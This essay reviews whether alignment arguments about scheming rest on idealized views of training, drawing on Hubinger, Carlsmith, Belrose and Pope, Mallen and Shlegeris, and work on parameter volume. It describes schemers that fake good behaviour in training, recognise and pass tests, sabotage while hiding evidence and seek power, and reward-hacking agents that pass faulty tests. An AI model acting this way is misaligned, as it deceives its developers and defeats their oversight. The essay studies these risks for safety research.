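# Whether alignment arguments about what training selects for hold for real optimizers

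## How training settles on one solution among many

The inductive bias of a training process is whatever makes it arrive at one solution rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Machine learning researchers study it mainly to explain why neural networks succeed on data outside the training set. It matters more in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because several well-known arguments there predict a trained model's goals from claims about which solutions training favours. The most alarming prediction concerns schemers, or deceptively aligned models, which perform well in training because this serves a different goal they mean to pursue later.

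Many of these arguments rely on an idealized picture of training as a search that returns the simplest good solution, or the one nearest the starting point. Actual training takes large steps, estimates its direction from small samples of the data, and uses update rules that change that direction. Any of these could change which solution training reaches.

### What the data leave open

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training starts from random parameters and changes them step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on the training examples. Even many examples usually do not determine the parameters of a large network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that many parameter settings have exactly the same loss. Once that loss reaches zero, it gives no further basis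 for choosing among them. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that a two-layer network with only 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions, even random ones.

Even a model with two parameters can have many solutions that fit the training data perfectly but make different predictions on new inputs. Suppose the model multiplies its two inputs by θ₁ and θ₂ and adds the results, and the only training example has inputs 1 and 2 and target 5. Every pair with θ₁ + 2θ₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (1, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 2.5). For the new inputs 1 and 0, these three pairs predict 1, 5 and 0 respectively.

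In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger uses an example from Ajeya Cotra. A network is trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. Classifying by colour and classifying by shape work equally well in training, but they give different answers on every test image. Only inductive bias determines which one the network learns, and according to Hubinger it always learns to classify by colour.

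Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks of three architectures on simple figures whose colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on figures whose cues pointed to different labels. All three architectures followed colour almost without exception, and in two of them accuracy on the other cues fell to chance, one in three. The ranking of cues was much the same across ten random starting points. When the experimenters removed colour as a cue, scale became dominant.

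Goals can be as ambiguous as cues. Levine recalls an agent that learned to play a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. Training rewarded "reach the coin" and "move right" equally, and moving the coin showed that the agent had learned to move right.

### Steps, noise and curvature

Gradient descent, the basic procedure for training a network, computes the gradient of the loss L (the direction in which it rises fastest) and moves the parameters θ a little way in the opposite direction:

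θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The number η is the learning rate, or step size. If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows to match, the jumps merge into a smooth curve, dθ/dτ = −∇L(θ), where τ is the time along it. This limit is called gradient flow. Theorists like it because smooth curves are much easier to analyse than jumps. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) gives the derivation and most of the standard definitions.

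Computing the gradient on the whole dataset at every step takes too much computation, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average but has a random error, called gradient noise, whose variance is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size.

Even the simplest version of this procedure favors some solutions over others. In the two-parameter model above, the gradient always lies along the direction (1, 2), so small steps from (0, 0) move the parameters along that line until they stop at (1, 2). Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares. The bias toward small parameters comes from the starting point and the update rule, not from the loss. Lavie and colleagues note that the same holds for linear regression in general when training starts from the origin.

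Large models are rarely trained with the plain rule. Adam, a very common choice, divides each parameter's step by the recent typical size of its gradient, so that parameters with small gradients still move. Muon, a newer optimizer, works on whole weight matrices. It keeps the directions of each matrix update but equalizes their strengths, the singular values, as *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) describes. In practice the equalization is approximate, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that it fails for directions whose singular values are small enough. Muon also usually trains only part of a network. According to *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025), AdamW, a variant of Adam, still trains the input and output layers and all parameters that are not matrices.

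The toy model shows why such changes could matter. Without its memory of past gradients, Adam moves both parameters by equal amounts, whatever the size of their gradients. Starting from (0, 0), it stops near (1.67, 1.67), which fits the training example as well as (1, 2) does. But for the inputs 1 and 0 it predicts 1.67 instead of 1, so the learned function is different even though the data, starting point and final loss are the same.

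Step size also affects which valleys training can settle in. Take a one-dimensional valley with loss L(θ) = ½λθ², whose bottom is at zero. Here λ is the curvature (the second derivative of the loss), so a larger λ means a narrower valley. The gradient is λθ, so each step of size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5, every step halves the distance to the bottom. With λ = 15, every step also halves the distance but overshoots to the other side, so θ zigzags inward. With λ = 25, every step lands further from the bottom than the last, and training cannot settle in the valley. The threshold is λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. Gradient flow converges to the bottom in all three cases.

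The loss of a real network has a curvature in every direction. Its second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, whose largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the most steeply curved direction. This eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and a solution is flat when its sharpness is low.

### Functions and algorithms

So far, "solution" has referred both to the function a network computes, which pairs every possible input with an output, and to the algorithm the network uses to compute it. Many algorithms can compute the same function. For example, a program can add the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, or it can multiply n by n + 1 and halve the result. Both methods give the same output for every n, so nobody could tell the two programs apart from their outputs alone. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) counts the distinction between functions and algorithms among the central lessons of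 logic and computer science for mathematics.

In the shapes and colours example, a few images with swapped colours are enough to tell which function a network has learned. Finding out which algorithm it uses takes more than that. Levine gives the example of networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a small closed system of symmetries. They compute products using some of the group's irreducible representations, which are elementary patterns belonging to the group, and the choice of patterns varies with the random seed.

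*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that when networks perform equally well in training but generalize differently, the cause is their internal algorithms and representations. It concludes that testing behaviour is not enough to assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Levine makes the narrower point that held-out test data from the training distribution cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on that distribution.

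An aligned model and a schemer give the same outputs throughout training, because the schemer plans to give those outputs. They differ mainly in the algorithm that produces them. The schemer would also act differently on some input, perhaps one showing that nobody is watching any more, but a developer can hardly count on including that input in a test, and a schemer that recognizes a test has every reason to pass it. Hubinger therefore considers inductive bias instead of behaviour, and measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in the network's weights. Hubinger argues in the talk that schemers do well by this measure, since a schemer can have almost any short goal.

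Much of the available evidence about which algorithms training favours is less direct than it looks. Experiments on inductive bias often record which function a network learned, because outputs are easy to check. But a bias towards simple functions does not entail a bias towards short algorithms, because a network may compute a simple function by a roundabout method. Scheming can be described as one such method, which produces well-behaved outputs.

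### Four meanings of "simple"

Many of the people who disagree about where training leads agree that it favors simple solutions, though they do not all mean the same thing by this.

In the alignment arguments, simplicity usually means that the algorithm or goal has a short description, measured in bits. No procedure can compute the shortest description in general, so experimenters need a proxy. Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest network, within one family, that could learn each cue's labels with under 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000. This ranking agrees well with which cues the networks tended to rely on. But the figures came from training networks, so they partly measure how easily networks learn each cue through training, which is what they are supposed to explain.

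Simplicity can also mean a large parameter volume, the share of parameter space occupied by networks that behave in a given way. If training sampled parameters at random and kept those that fit the data, volume alone would determine how likely each solution was. Volumes can differ greatly, even with only two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², the region with loss below 0.0001 is a disc with an area of about 0.0003. If the loss is a²b², an example Levine uses, every point on either axis is a perfect solution, and the region has an area of about 0.22, some 700 times larger. In singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, a simple solution is one surrounded by a large region of low loss like this, however many parameters it has. Levine adds that the theory applies exactly to Bayesian learning but not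 directly to SGD.

Others equate simple solutions with flat ones. Flatness resembles volume, but it describes a single point. Suppose a network's output depends only on the product ab of two weights, and the loss is a²b². The points (1, 0) and (0.1, 0) compute the same function with zero loss, but the sharpness is 2 at the first point and 0.02 at the second.

In a last usage, a simple solution is one that relies on few features, or on weight matrices of low rank (built from few independent directions), because training learns strong patterns before weak ones. Levine describes a case that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved exactly, in which the network's layers only multiply by matrices. Under gradient flow from small initial weights, a pattern of strength s takes time of order 1/s to learn once the network starts learning it, and the network starts learning strong patterns earlier, so the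 error falls in steps. This kind of simplicity may depend on the update rule. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that, for two-layer networks on one synthetic task, SGD shows a simplicity bias while Adam learns richer features.

The four meanings need not agree. Scimeca and colleagues found that shape was a more complex cue than scale, needing almost four times as many parameters, but had a wider basin. They could push a shape-based network further from its solution before retraining turned it to another cue. Colour needed the fewest parameters and had the widest basin, so the colour example makes the agreement look more general than it is. An argument can easily switch from one meaning to another. Hubinger reasons about the length of code, but cites as evidence experiments on how often random weights produce a given function, which measure volume.

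### Ideal and real optimizers

The definitions of description length and parameter volume don't include a step size, batch size or update rule. If these quantities decide the outcome of training, the choice of optimizer should hardly matter. The preference for colour gives some support for this. Scimeca and colleagues trained two of their architectures with Adam and the third with a form of SGD, and the trained networks relied on colour every time. The comparison is weak, though, because the architecture changed along with the optimizer.

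A more recent experiment with colours came out differently. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained a small network to tell handwritten digits below five from the rest, using images tinted so that colour matched the label 90% of the time. They trained it once with the gradient of the full dataset and once with batches of 128 images, and both runs reached 100% accuracy on the training data. They then compared how individual images influenced the parameters, and found that the images still grouped by colour after full-batch training but grouped by digit after mini-batch training. Colour alone could not fit these data, so the full-batch network must also have memorized exceptions, and the case is less evenly balanced than Cotra's. Still, the change in gradient noise coincided with a change in the feature around which the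 network was organized, while ordinary test accuracy differed little (97.1% against 98.1%).

*Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports something similar for financial forecasting, where different optimizers produced different functions with statistically indistinguishable test errors. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce, as well as for speed. None of these results is about goals, and scheming doesn't arise in a task like sorting digits. But the alignment arguments are about an idealized optimizer, and it remains an open question whether their predictions about goals and deception change for the real optimizers that developers use.

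## The alignment arguments and what each assumes about training

The main theoretical arguments about scheming compare different kinds of finished model that would all perform well in training, to work out which kind a training run is most likely to produce. The most detailed treatment is *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy.

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins within an episode, the period over which training pressures the model to get results. Carlsmith describes four kinds of model that could do well. A training saint wants what the developers reward, which is coins collected within the episode. A reward-seeker wants the reward itself. A model with a misgeneralized goal wants something that happened to accompany coins throughout training. A schemer has a goal beyond the episode, which could be almost anything,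 and collects coins only to gain power later. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own situation and was trained with ordinary methods.

### Simplicity

Hubinger's simplicity argument, in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, concerns low path dependence, where similar training runs reach essentially the same solution whatever happens along the way. Hubinger treats high path dependence separately. The simplicity argument assumes that training is so thorough that only a model that fully understands the developers' aims can do well. Three kinds of model meet this condition. An internally aligned model has the developers' aims as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model is a schemer. Hubinger illustrates them with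 the researcher Buck Shlegeris's analogy of three ways to follow the Bible. Jesus Christ shares God's values, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal obeys for fear of hell.

Hubinger then divides each model into a world model, an optimization procedure that finds ways to achieve things in that world, and a goal. If K stands for description length, then

K(model) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimization procedure) + K(goal)

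All three kinds of model need to understand the world and plan equally well, so Hubinger takes the first two terms to be the same for each, leaving only the goals to differ. The internally aligned model has to contain the whole training objective. The corrigibly aligned model needs a pointer, a description that always leads it to what the developers want. The schemer needs only the simplest long-term goal, such as acquiring paperclips. As the training objective becomes more complicated, the aligned goals get longer while the schemer's goal stays the same length, so at some point the schemer becomes the simplest of the three.

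A schemer also has to work out that it should behave well. Hubinger treats this as making the model slower but not more complex, because the model can derive the conclusion each time it runs. The reasoning takes place in the activations, the temporary values a network computes for each input, so the weights don't have to store the conclusion.

What developers could do about a schemer depends on how much simpler it is than an aligned model. Hubinger suggests that if aligned models are 10 bits more complex, a fairly modest change such as training an ensemble of models might make up the difference. If they are 10,000 bits more complex, developers might need a fundamentally different way of training. Hubinger does not know which is closer to the truth.

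Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could affect the outcome of training. It could contribute to reward, because a model whose goal takes up fewer parameters has more left for the task and so performs slightly better. Or it could be an extra criterion, favouring one model over another even when both get the same reward. Only the extra criterion is an inductive bias, because an inductive bias chooses among models that fit the training data equally well, and models that differ in reward do not.

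In discussion with Carlsmith, Hubinger argued that these are two views of the same question, because one can hold the bias fixed and compare rewards, or hold the reward fixed and compare biases. Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the choice of view unimportant. He gave the example of somebody who is looking very hard for a cheap house and also has some other, obscure criteria. Looking at the prices seems the best way to predict which house they will buy. The distinction also affects what the argument requires of an optimizer, which only has to respond to small gains in performance if simplicity works through reward. If simplicity is an extra criterion, something in the training process has to favour short descriptions for their own sake.

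Carlsmith also questions the size of a schemer's simplicity advantage. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters that a network uses for an algorithm. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Then honesty takes up at most about a million parameters, a millionth of the model. A schemer still needs the concept, because it has to know what the developers want in order to fake it, so it can save parameters only by connecting its motives to a simpler concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any of them, so at one bit per parameter the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters.

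Carlsmith also doubts that schemers differ from other models only in their goals. A schemer has to reason about when to behave well and when to stop, and this reasoning could require extra parameters. If training selected very strongly for simple goals, and the path it took didn't affect the result, a model trained to collect gold coins might end up wanting to maximize hydrogen because that was the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, and notes that common stories about schemers give them goals with some connection to their training.

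As an argument about inductive bias, Hubinger's case requires the optimizer to favour, among models with equal reward, those whose goals have short descriptions. This simplicity bias has to outweigh the optimizer's other biases. The optimizer also has to arrive at such a goal regardless of the goals the model had earlier in training.

### Speed

An argument on the other side starts from the extra reasoning that scheming requires, compared with simply wanting to do the task. In Carlsmith's breakdown, a schemer has to conclude that performing well in training serves its long-term goal. It also has to keep checking whether to stop pretending yet, while its developers may be setting traps for it. If it sabotages their work in the meantime, it has to plan the sabotage and hide the evidence.

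As with simplicity, the extra computation that scheming requires could lower reward, because that computation is not available for the task. Or the optimizer could favour fast algorithms even when they earn no more reward than slow ones.

Carlsmith's rough calculation assumes a network that performs up to 10,000 sequential steps for each input and needs ten of them to decide to play along with training. The schemer then loses 0.1% of its computation, while its simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters by the estimate above. Carlsmith guesses that the loss of speed outweighs the gain in simplicity. The calculation might not apply to a model that can reason about scheming while it works on the task, or to one that can remember its decision instead of making it again for every input.

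Carlsmith also suggests, more speculatively, that a model that cares about its task might outperform a schemer. In the same way, someone who loves stacking bricks may do it better than an equally clever person who does it only for the money, because the enthusiast's tastes and habits suit the work.

Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower, but doesn't expect this to help much, because a strong bias towards speed would make models worse. In experiments with translation models of different sizes, error on new text was highest at about the size where the models could just fit their training data, and larger models did better. Hubinger treats the smallest model that fits the data as roughly the one a speed bias would select. On this view, real-world data follow simple rules more than ones that are fast to compute, so developers who want good generalization will move towards simplicity and away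 from speed.

Developers could try to make the extra reasoning that scheming requires a greater disadvantage without going so far. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in text that people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to detect. If scheming's disadvantage in speed is much larger than its advantage in simplicity, training need only give speed some weight to discourage scheming. Hubinger considers a bias towards low average computation, which would encourage a model to use as little computation as it can on each input. This might discourage deception on easy inputs, but Hubinger thinks deception could still be the easiest way to get the right answer on inputs that require long reasoning anyway.

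The speed argument assumes an optimizer that responds to very small amounts of extra computation. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the extent to which training allows models to fall short of the best possible performance. With enough slack, a 0.1% difference in computation could matter less than the point at which the developers happened to stop training, and a 0.0001% difference in parameters would matter even less. Gradient noise might also hide such differences.

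### Counting

The counting argument is that a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer can get high reward with almost any long-term goal. In this sense, more of the models that perform well are schemers, so, other things being equal, one should expect training to produce a schemer. The argument doesn't require the schemer's goal to be simple.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and hesitates to accept it. On its most natural reading, it assumes that training is equally likely to select each individual model, or at least that nobody knows enough to assign unequal probabilities. But training might favour one class of models over another. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that ratio is weak evidence of where Bob had dinner, because he may prefer Mexican food.

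Carlsmith also points out that training can overcome a very large imbalance between schemer-like goals and others. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal that gets high reward. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel this imbalance, and a very large training run might well involve more than a million. But those steps would select against schemers only if non-schemers had some advantage in training, such as needing less computation.

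Carlsmith finds a "hazy" counting argument more persuasive. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals makes scheming a serious hypothesis but does not determine its probability. By contrast, Carlsmith would not give much weight to the possibility that a model performs well because it wants the laboratory's staff to get pay rises, since that depends on one peculiar goal.

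The strict version of the counting argument assumes that the optimizer chooses as if at random among the models that perform well, with equal chances for each. The hazy version assumes only that no known property of the optimizer would keep training away from schemers. Carlsmith describes it as mainly a move towards agnosticism.

### The overfitting parody

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers the counting argument with a parody, in which the same kind of reasoning leads to the conclusion that training should produce networks that overfit, meaning that they memorize the training examples without learning the pattern behind them. A network that generalizes has to implement a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are more overfitting networks than generalizing ones. In practice, trained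 networks usually generalize.

Belrose and Pope use the example of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and researchers trained a network on only 992 problems. A function that gets all 992 right can still give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008 problems. Only a tiny fraction of these functions get even half of the other problems right, yet the network generalized. The parody also implies that larger networks generalize worse, because they can represent more bad functions, but wider networks usually generalize better.

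Training can also find networks that generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fit the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the test data. Many of them were close, in parameter space, to the well-generalizing networks that ordinary SGD finds.

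A comment under the essay makes a similar point about the video game in which an agent learned to move right instead of reaching the coin. When researchers put the coin in a random place in a couple of percent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin, even though countless stranger rules would have fitted those episodes equally well.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possible outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one chooses the two ends of the chord at random, 1/2 if one chooses a random point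 along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one chooses the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

So "random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made. The same post compares counting goals to drawing a flat map of the world, where Greenland can look almost as large as Africa. A critic replied in the comments that friendly goals would take up very little room on almost any reasonable map. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments and gave a biological counterexample. Most DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce no legs, but evolution produced legs without much difficulty.

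Belrose and Pope consider one defence of the argument, which is that the principle of indifference may be legitimate for whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If a goal in a separate slot explains a model's behaviour, one could then count goals but not functions, and the parody would fail. They reply that a goal is usually just a convenient description of patterns in behaviour. They also doubt that training would produce a separate slot, because a system that can pursue any goal has to retain a lot of information that is useless for its actual task. This defence therefore also assumes that the optimizer produces models with separable goals.

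Hubinger replied that the parody counts functions, whereas a sound counting argument has to count algorithms, including all the different ways of implementing each one. Suppose, for example, that a network's parameters amount to a program of 1,000 bits. A program that memorizes the training data needs 600 of them, and one that follows the general rule needs 100. The remaining bits can take any value without affecting the answers in training. There are then 2⁴⁰⁰ programs that memorize and 2⁹⁰⁰ that follow the rule, which is 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many. If we count this way, we should expect neural networks to generalize well, as they do.

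Another comment on the essay equates counting with simplicity, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free. This saves the form of the argument, but a defender can no longer just list many possible schemer goals. They have to show that schemers take up more of the space of programs or parameters than aligned models do, which is a factual question about networks.

Belrose and Pope also apply the parody to the hazy version. By its reasoning, overfitting deserved substantial weight because there are many ways to overfit. Carlsmith accepted that someone who knew nothing about how neural networks behave could reasonably have taken overfitting seriously, even though it turned out not to happen. The hazy argument starts from ignorance about inductive bias, and the success of neural networks only partly removes that ignorance. Their success is evidence against scheming if the bias that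 prevents overfitting also works against schemers.

Belrose and Pope think that what researchers know about inductive bias suggests that training is unlikely to produce a schemer. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. Deep networks also behave like collections of shallower ones, which might make the schemer's chain of reasoning hard to implement. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

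### Behavioural selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines these considerations. It starts from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. A model contains many cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what it does. For example, one pattern might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. If reaching earns reward, training strengthens the pattern. The paper defines a motivation as a pattern that supports whatever actions it predicts will lead to a certain result.

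Mallen and Shlegeris judge how fit a motivation is by drawing a causal diagram and tracing how far the actions it leads to would help it keep its influence in deployment. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Wanting only to pass the correct tests is not the fittest motivation, because the agent could get more reward by also passing the faulty tests and pleasing the scoring model. In general, if the reward is flawed, the motivations that developers intend are less fit than some others.

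Very different motives can be maximally fit. A reward-seeker wants reward, which is what causes training to strengthen its motives. A schemer wants something it can get only if its motives survive training, such as long-term power. A "kludge", a mixture of motives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour, can also be fit. For example, one motive might make the agent pass tests when there are any, and another might make it please the user when there is one. These agents could act identically throughout training but quite differently in deployment. Reward-seekers would probably keep following whatever incentives they met, schemers would try to gain power, and a kludge's behaviour would depend on which motives it contained.

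Reward therefore narrows the range of motives that training could produce, but does not determine which one results. Mallen and Shlegeris compare the process to Bayesian inference, in which evidence revises a prior. Selection by reward is the evidence, and the prior covers everything else that makes a motive more or less likely, including simplicity, speed and counting. One general motive may need fewer parameters than a collection of special ones, which favours reward-seekers and schemers over mixtures. Counting favours schemers over reward-seekers, while speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, and perhaps mixtures over both. Unused machinery may also tend to degrade, so a schemer that only ever pursues reward in training might lose its other aims and become a reward-seeker.

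Pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text, is another source of the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris note that many models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying certain forms of cheating that would have been rewarded. Training cannot strengthen behaviour that never occurs, so these models stay closer to their pretrained habits. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore don't expect training always to produce the fittest motive. More reinforcement learning should weaken the influence of pretraining, but not necessarily every other part of the prior.

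Developers also select among models after training. As a test, they might offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a schemer that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to refuse. Such tests may therefore remove reward-seekers and leave competent schemers.

The basic version of the model assumes idealized reinforcement learning, in which each update strengthens cognitive patterns according to the reward their actions earned. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that real algorithms have quirks that the diagram leaves out. They also say the model would be of little use if outcomes depended heavily on the order of events. For example, early punishment for a crude form of cheating might stop an agent from ever trying a subtle form that would have gone unpunished. In 2026 Mallen added that the model leaves out how AI systems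 might change their own motives by reflecting on them or influencing one another, which could matter more than selection in training.

### A 20-bit advantage

An invented example makes it easier to see how much depends on the strength of a simplicity bias. Suppose that, among goals that earn equal reward, training gives a goal with a description length of K bits a prior weight proportional to

2^(−bK)

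where b measures how strongly training favours short descriptions. Suppose also that the schemer's goal is 20 bits shorter than the aligned one. The odds in favour of the schemer's goal are then 2^(20b) to one. If b = 1, this is about a million to one. If b = 0.1, it is only four to one. At b = 0 the difference in length has no effect, and if b is negative, training disfavours the shorter goal: at b = −0.1, the odds are four to one against it. The simplicity argument therefore turns on the strength and sign of b, and not only on which goal is shorter.

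Under the same formula, simplicity and counting can favour different goals. There are up to 2ᴷ different goals with a description of K bits, so their combined weight can be as high as 2ᴷ × 2^(−bK), or 2^((1−b)K). At b = 1, the goals of every length have the same combined weight. At b = 0.1, goals 20 bits longer have 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) times the combined weight, although each goal is less likely. If most long goals led to scheming, schemers would still be favoured as a class under a weak simplicity bias, because of their number rather than their simplicity. The strict counting argument corresponds to b = 0, where every goal has the same weight.

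A speed bias would count against scheming. If scheming takes ten extra steps of reasoning, and each step reduces a model's weight as much as two extra bits of description would, the penalty exactly cancels scheming's 20-bit simplicity advantage.

Both b and the penalty for extra steps are properties of the training process, not of the goals themselves, so the architecture, step size, gradient noise and update rule could all affect them.

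| Argument | What it assumes about the optimizer | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity favours schemers | It favours goals with short descriptions, strongly enough to outweigh its other biases, whatever the route | A weak or negative b; a bias towards some other kind of simplicity; a schemer's planning that needs many parameters of its own |
| Speed disfavours schemers | It responds to small costs in computation, through reward or as a separate bias | Enough slack or noise to hide the costs; models that remember their decision or plan in parallel |
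| Strict counting | It selects each well-performing model with equal probability | A preference for one class of models over another; no justified way of counting |
| Hazy counting | Nothing definite, only that no known bias keeps training away from schemers | Good evidence of a bias against schemers |
| Behavioural selection | It strengthens motives according to the reward their actions earn, with little dependence on the order of events | Strong path dependence; rewarded behaviour that the model never tries; updates that strengthen motives for reasons other than reward |

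## The view that parameter volume decides and the optimizer hardly matters

Counting arguments need a way to count models, and parameter volume provides one. If training behaved like random sampling from the parameter settings that fit the training data well, the chance of getting a schemer would be the share of those settings that are schemers, and the optimizer would hardly affect it. Several researchers who study why neural networks generalize think this roughly describes real training.

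### Random networks and simple functions

The view grew out of experiments on untrained networks. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew its parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function came up.

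Some functions came up many times, whereas almost certainly none would have come up twice if all were equally likely. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸). By this rule, the most common function takes up about 1% of parameter space, and the rarest has a probability about 39 orders of magnitude smaller. Ten billion samples can directly show only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest is extrapolation.

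The common functions were simple, in the sense that their tables of outputs compressed well. Valle Pérez and colleagues explain this with a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + c)

Here K(f) approximates the description length of the function f, and the constants a and c depend on the network but not on f. The bound has the same form as the prior weight 2^(−bK) in the 20-bit example, except that K measures a function instead of a goal. Because it is only an upper bound, it means that complex functions must be rare, but a particular simple function can be rare too.

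Most real tasks have a lot of structure, so a bias towards simple functions would help networks generalize. When the researchers trained the same small network on a complex function, it generalized badly.

To extend their argument from random networks to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues explicitly assume that SGD samples the parameters with zero training error close to uniformly. They tested this on the small network with Adam and another variant of SGD, because plain SGD failed to reach zero error. The frequencies of individual functions were close to those expected from random sampling, with some scatter. They considered the question far from settled. They also noted that replacing SGD with full-batch gradient descent usually changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most, and said they aimed to explain the bulk of generalization, which such differences do not affect.

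### Trained networks compared with random ones

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the assumption on larger networks and more realistic data. They trained each network between 10,000 and a million times from different random starting points and recorded which function each run produced. They defined a function as the labels a network gives to a fixed set of test examples once it gets every training example right.

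They then needed the probability that a randomly drawn network computes the same function, given that it fits the training data. This is the function's Bayesian posterior probability, with the distribution of starting parameters as the prior. Random networks that fit the data are far too rare to find by trial and error, so the researchers used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that is exactly equivalent to random networks of infinite width.

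The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images and on film reviews, and for Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop as well as SGD. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fitted the training data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training nearly always found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias, and that the optimizer has a "second order" effect. For example, changing the batch size altered how often Adam found particular functions, but changing the learning rate could compensate.

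This is the best direct evidence that the choice of optimizer is secondary, and it covers the kind of adaptive update rule that developers use. But all the tasks had only two classes, and the networks were wide enough for the Gaussian process to be a good approximation. Most runs also stopped at the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors, and further training can change a network a lot. The experiment also counts two algorithms as one function if they give the same labels on the test set, so it helps little with Hubinger's question of which algorithm training finds.

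### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues gave the volume hypothesis its name in 2022. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish a strong version from more realistic ones. (Belrose also co-wrote the overfitting parody of the counting argument.) In the strong version, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability density of ending at parameters θ is proportional to

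ρ(θ) e^(−L(θ))

where ρ is the prior, which comes from the distribution of starting parameters, and L is the loss on the training data. If two kinds of solution have equally low loss, training can favour one only because it takes up more of the space, as measured by ρ. The optimizer's job is to lower the loss, and the architecture's job is to make simple functions abundant.

Scherlis and Belrose think the strong version is probably false for real networks, because it fails even inside a single valley. If a valley has curvature 1 in one direction and 10 in another, a Bayesian sampler would spread out about three times as widely along the shallow direction as along the steep one. Under gradient flow, however, a cloud of starting points shrinks by a factor of e^(−t) in the shallow direction and e^(−10t) in the steep one. By time t = 1, a cloud that started round is about 8,000 times as wide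 in the shallow direction as in the steep one. Adding equal noise in all directions would eventually restore the Bayesian shape, but gradient noise tends to be stronger in steep directions.

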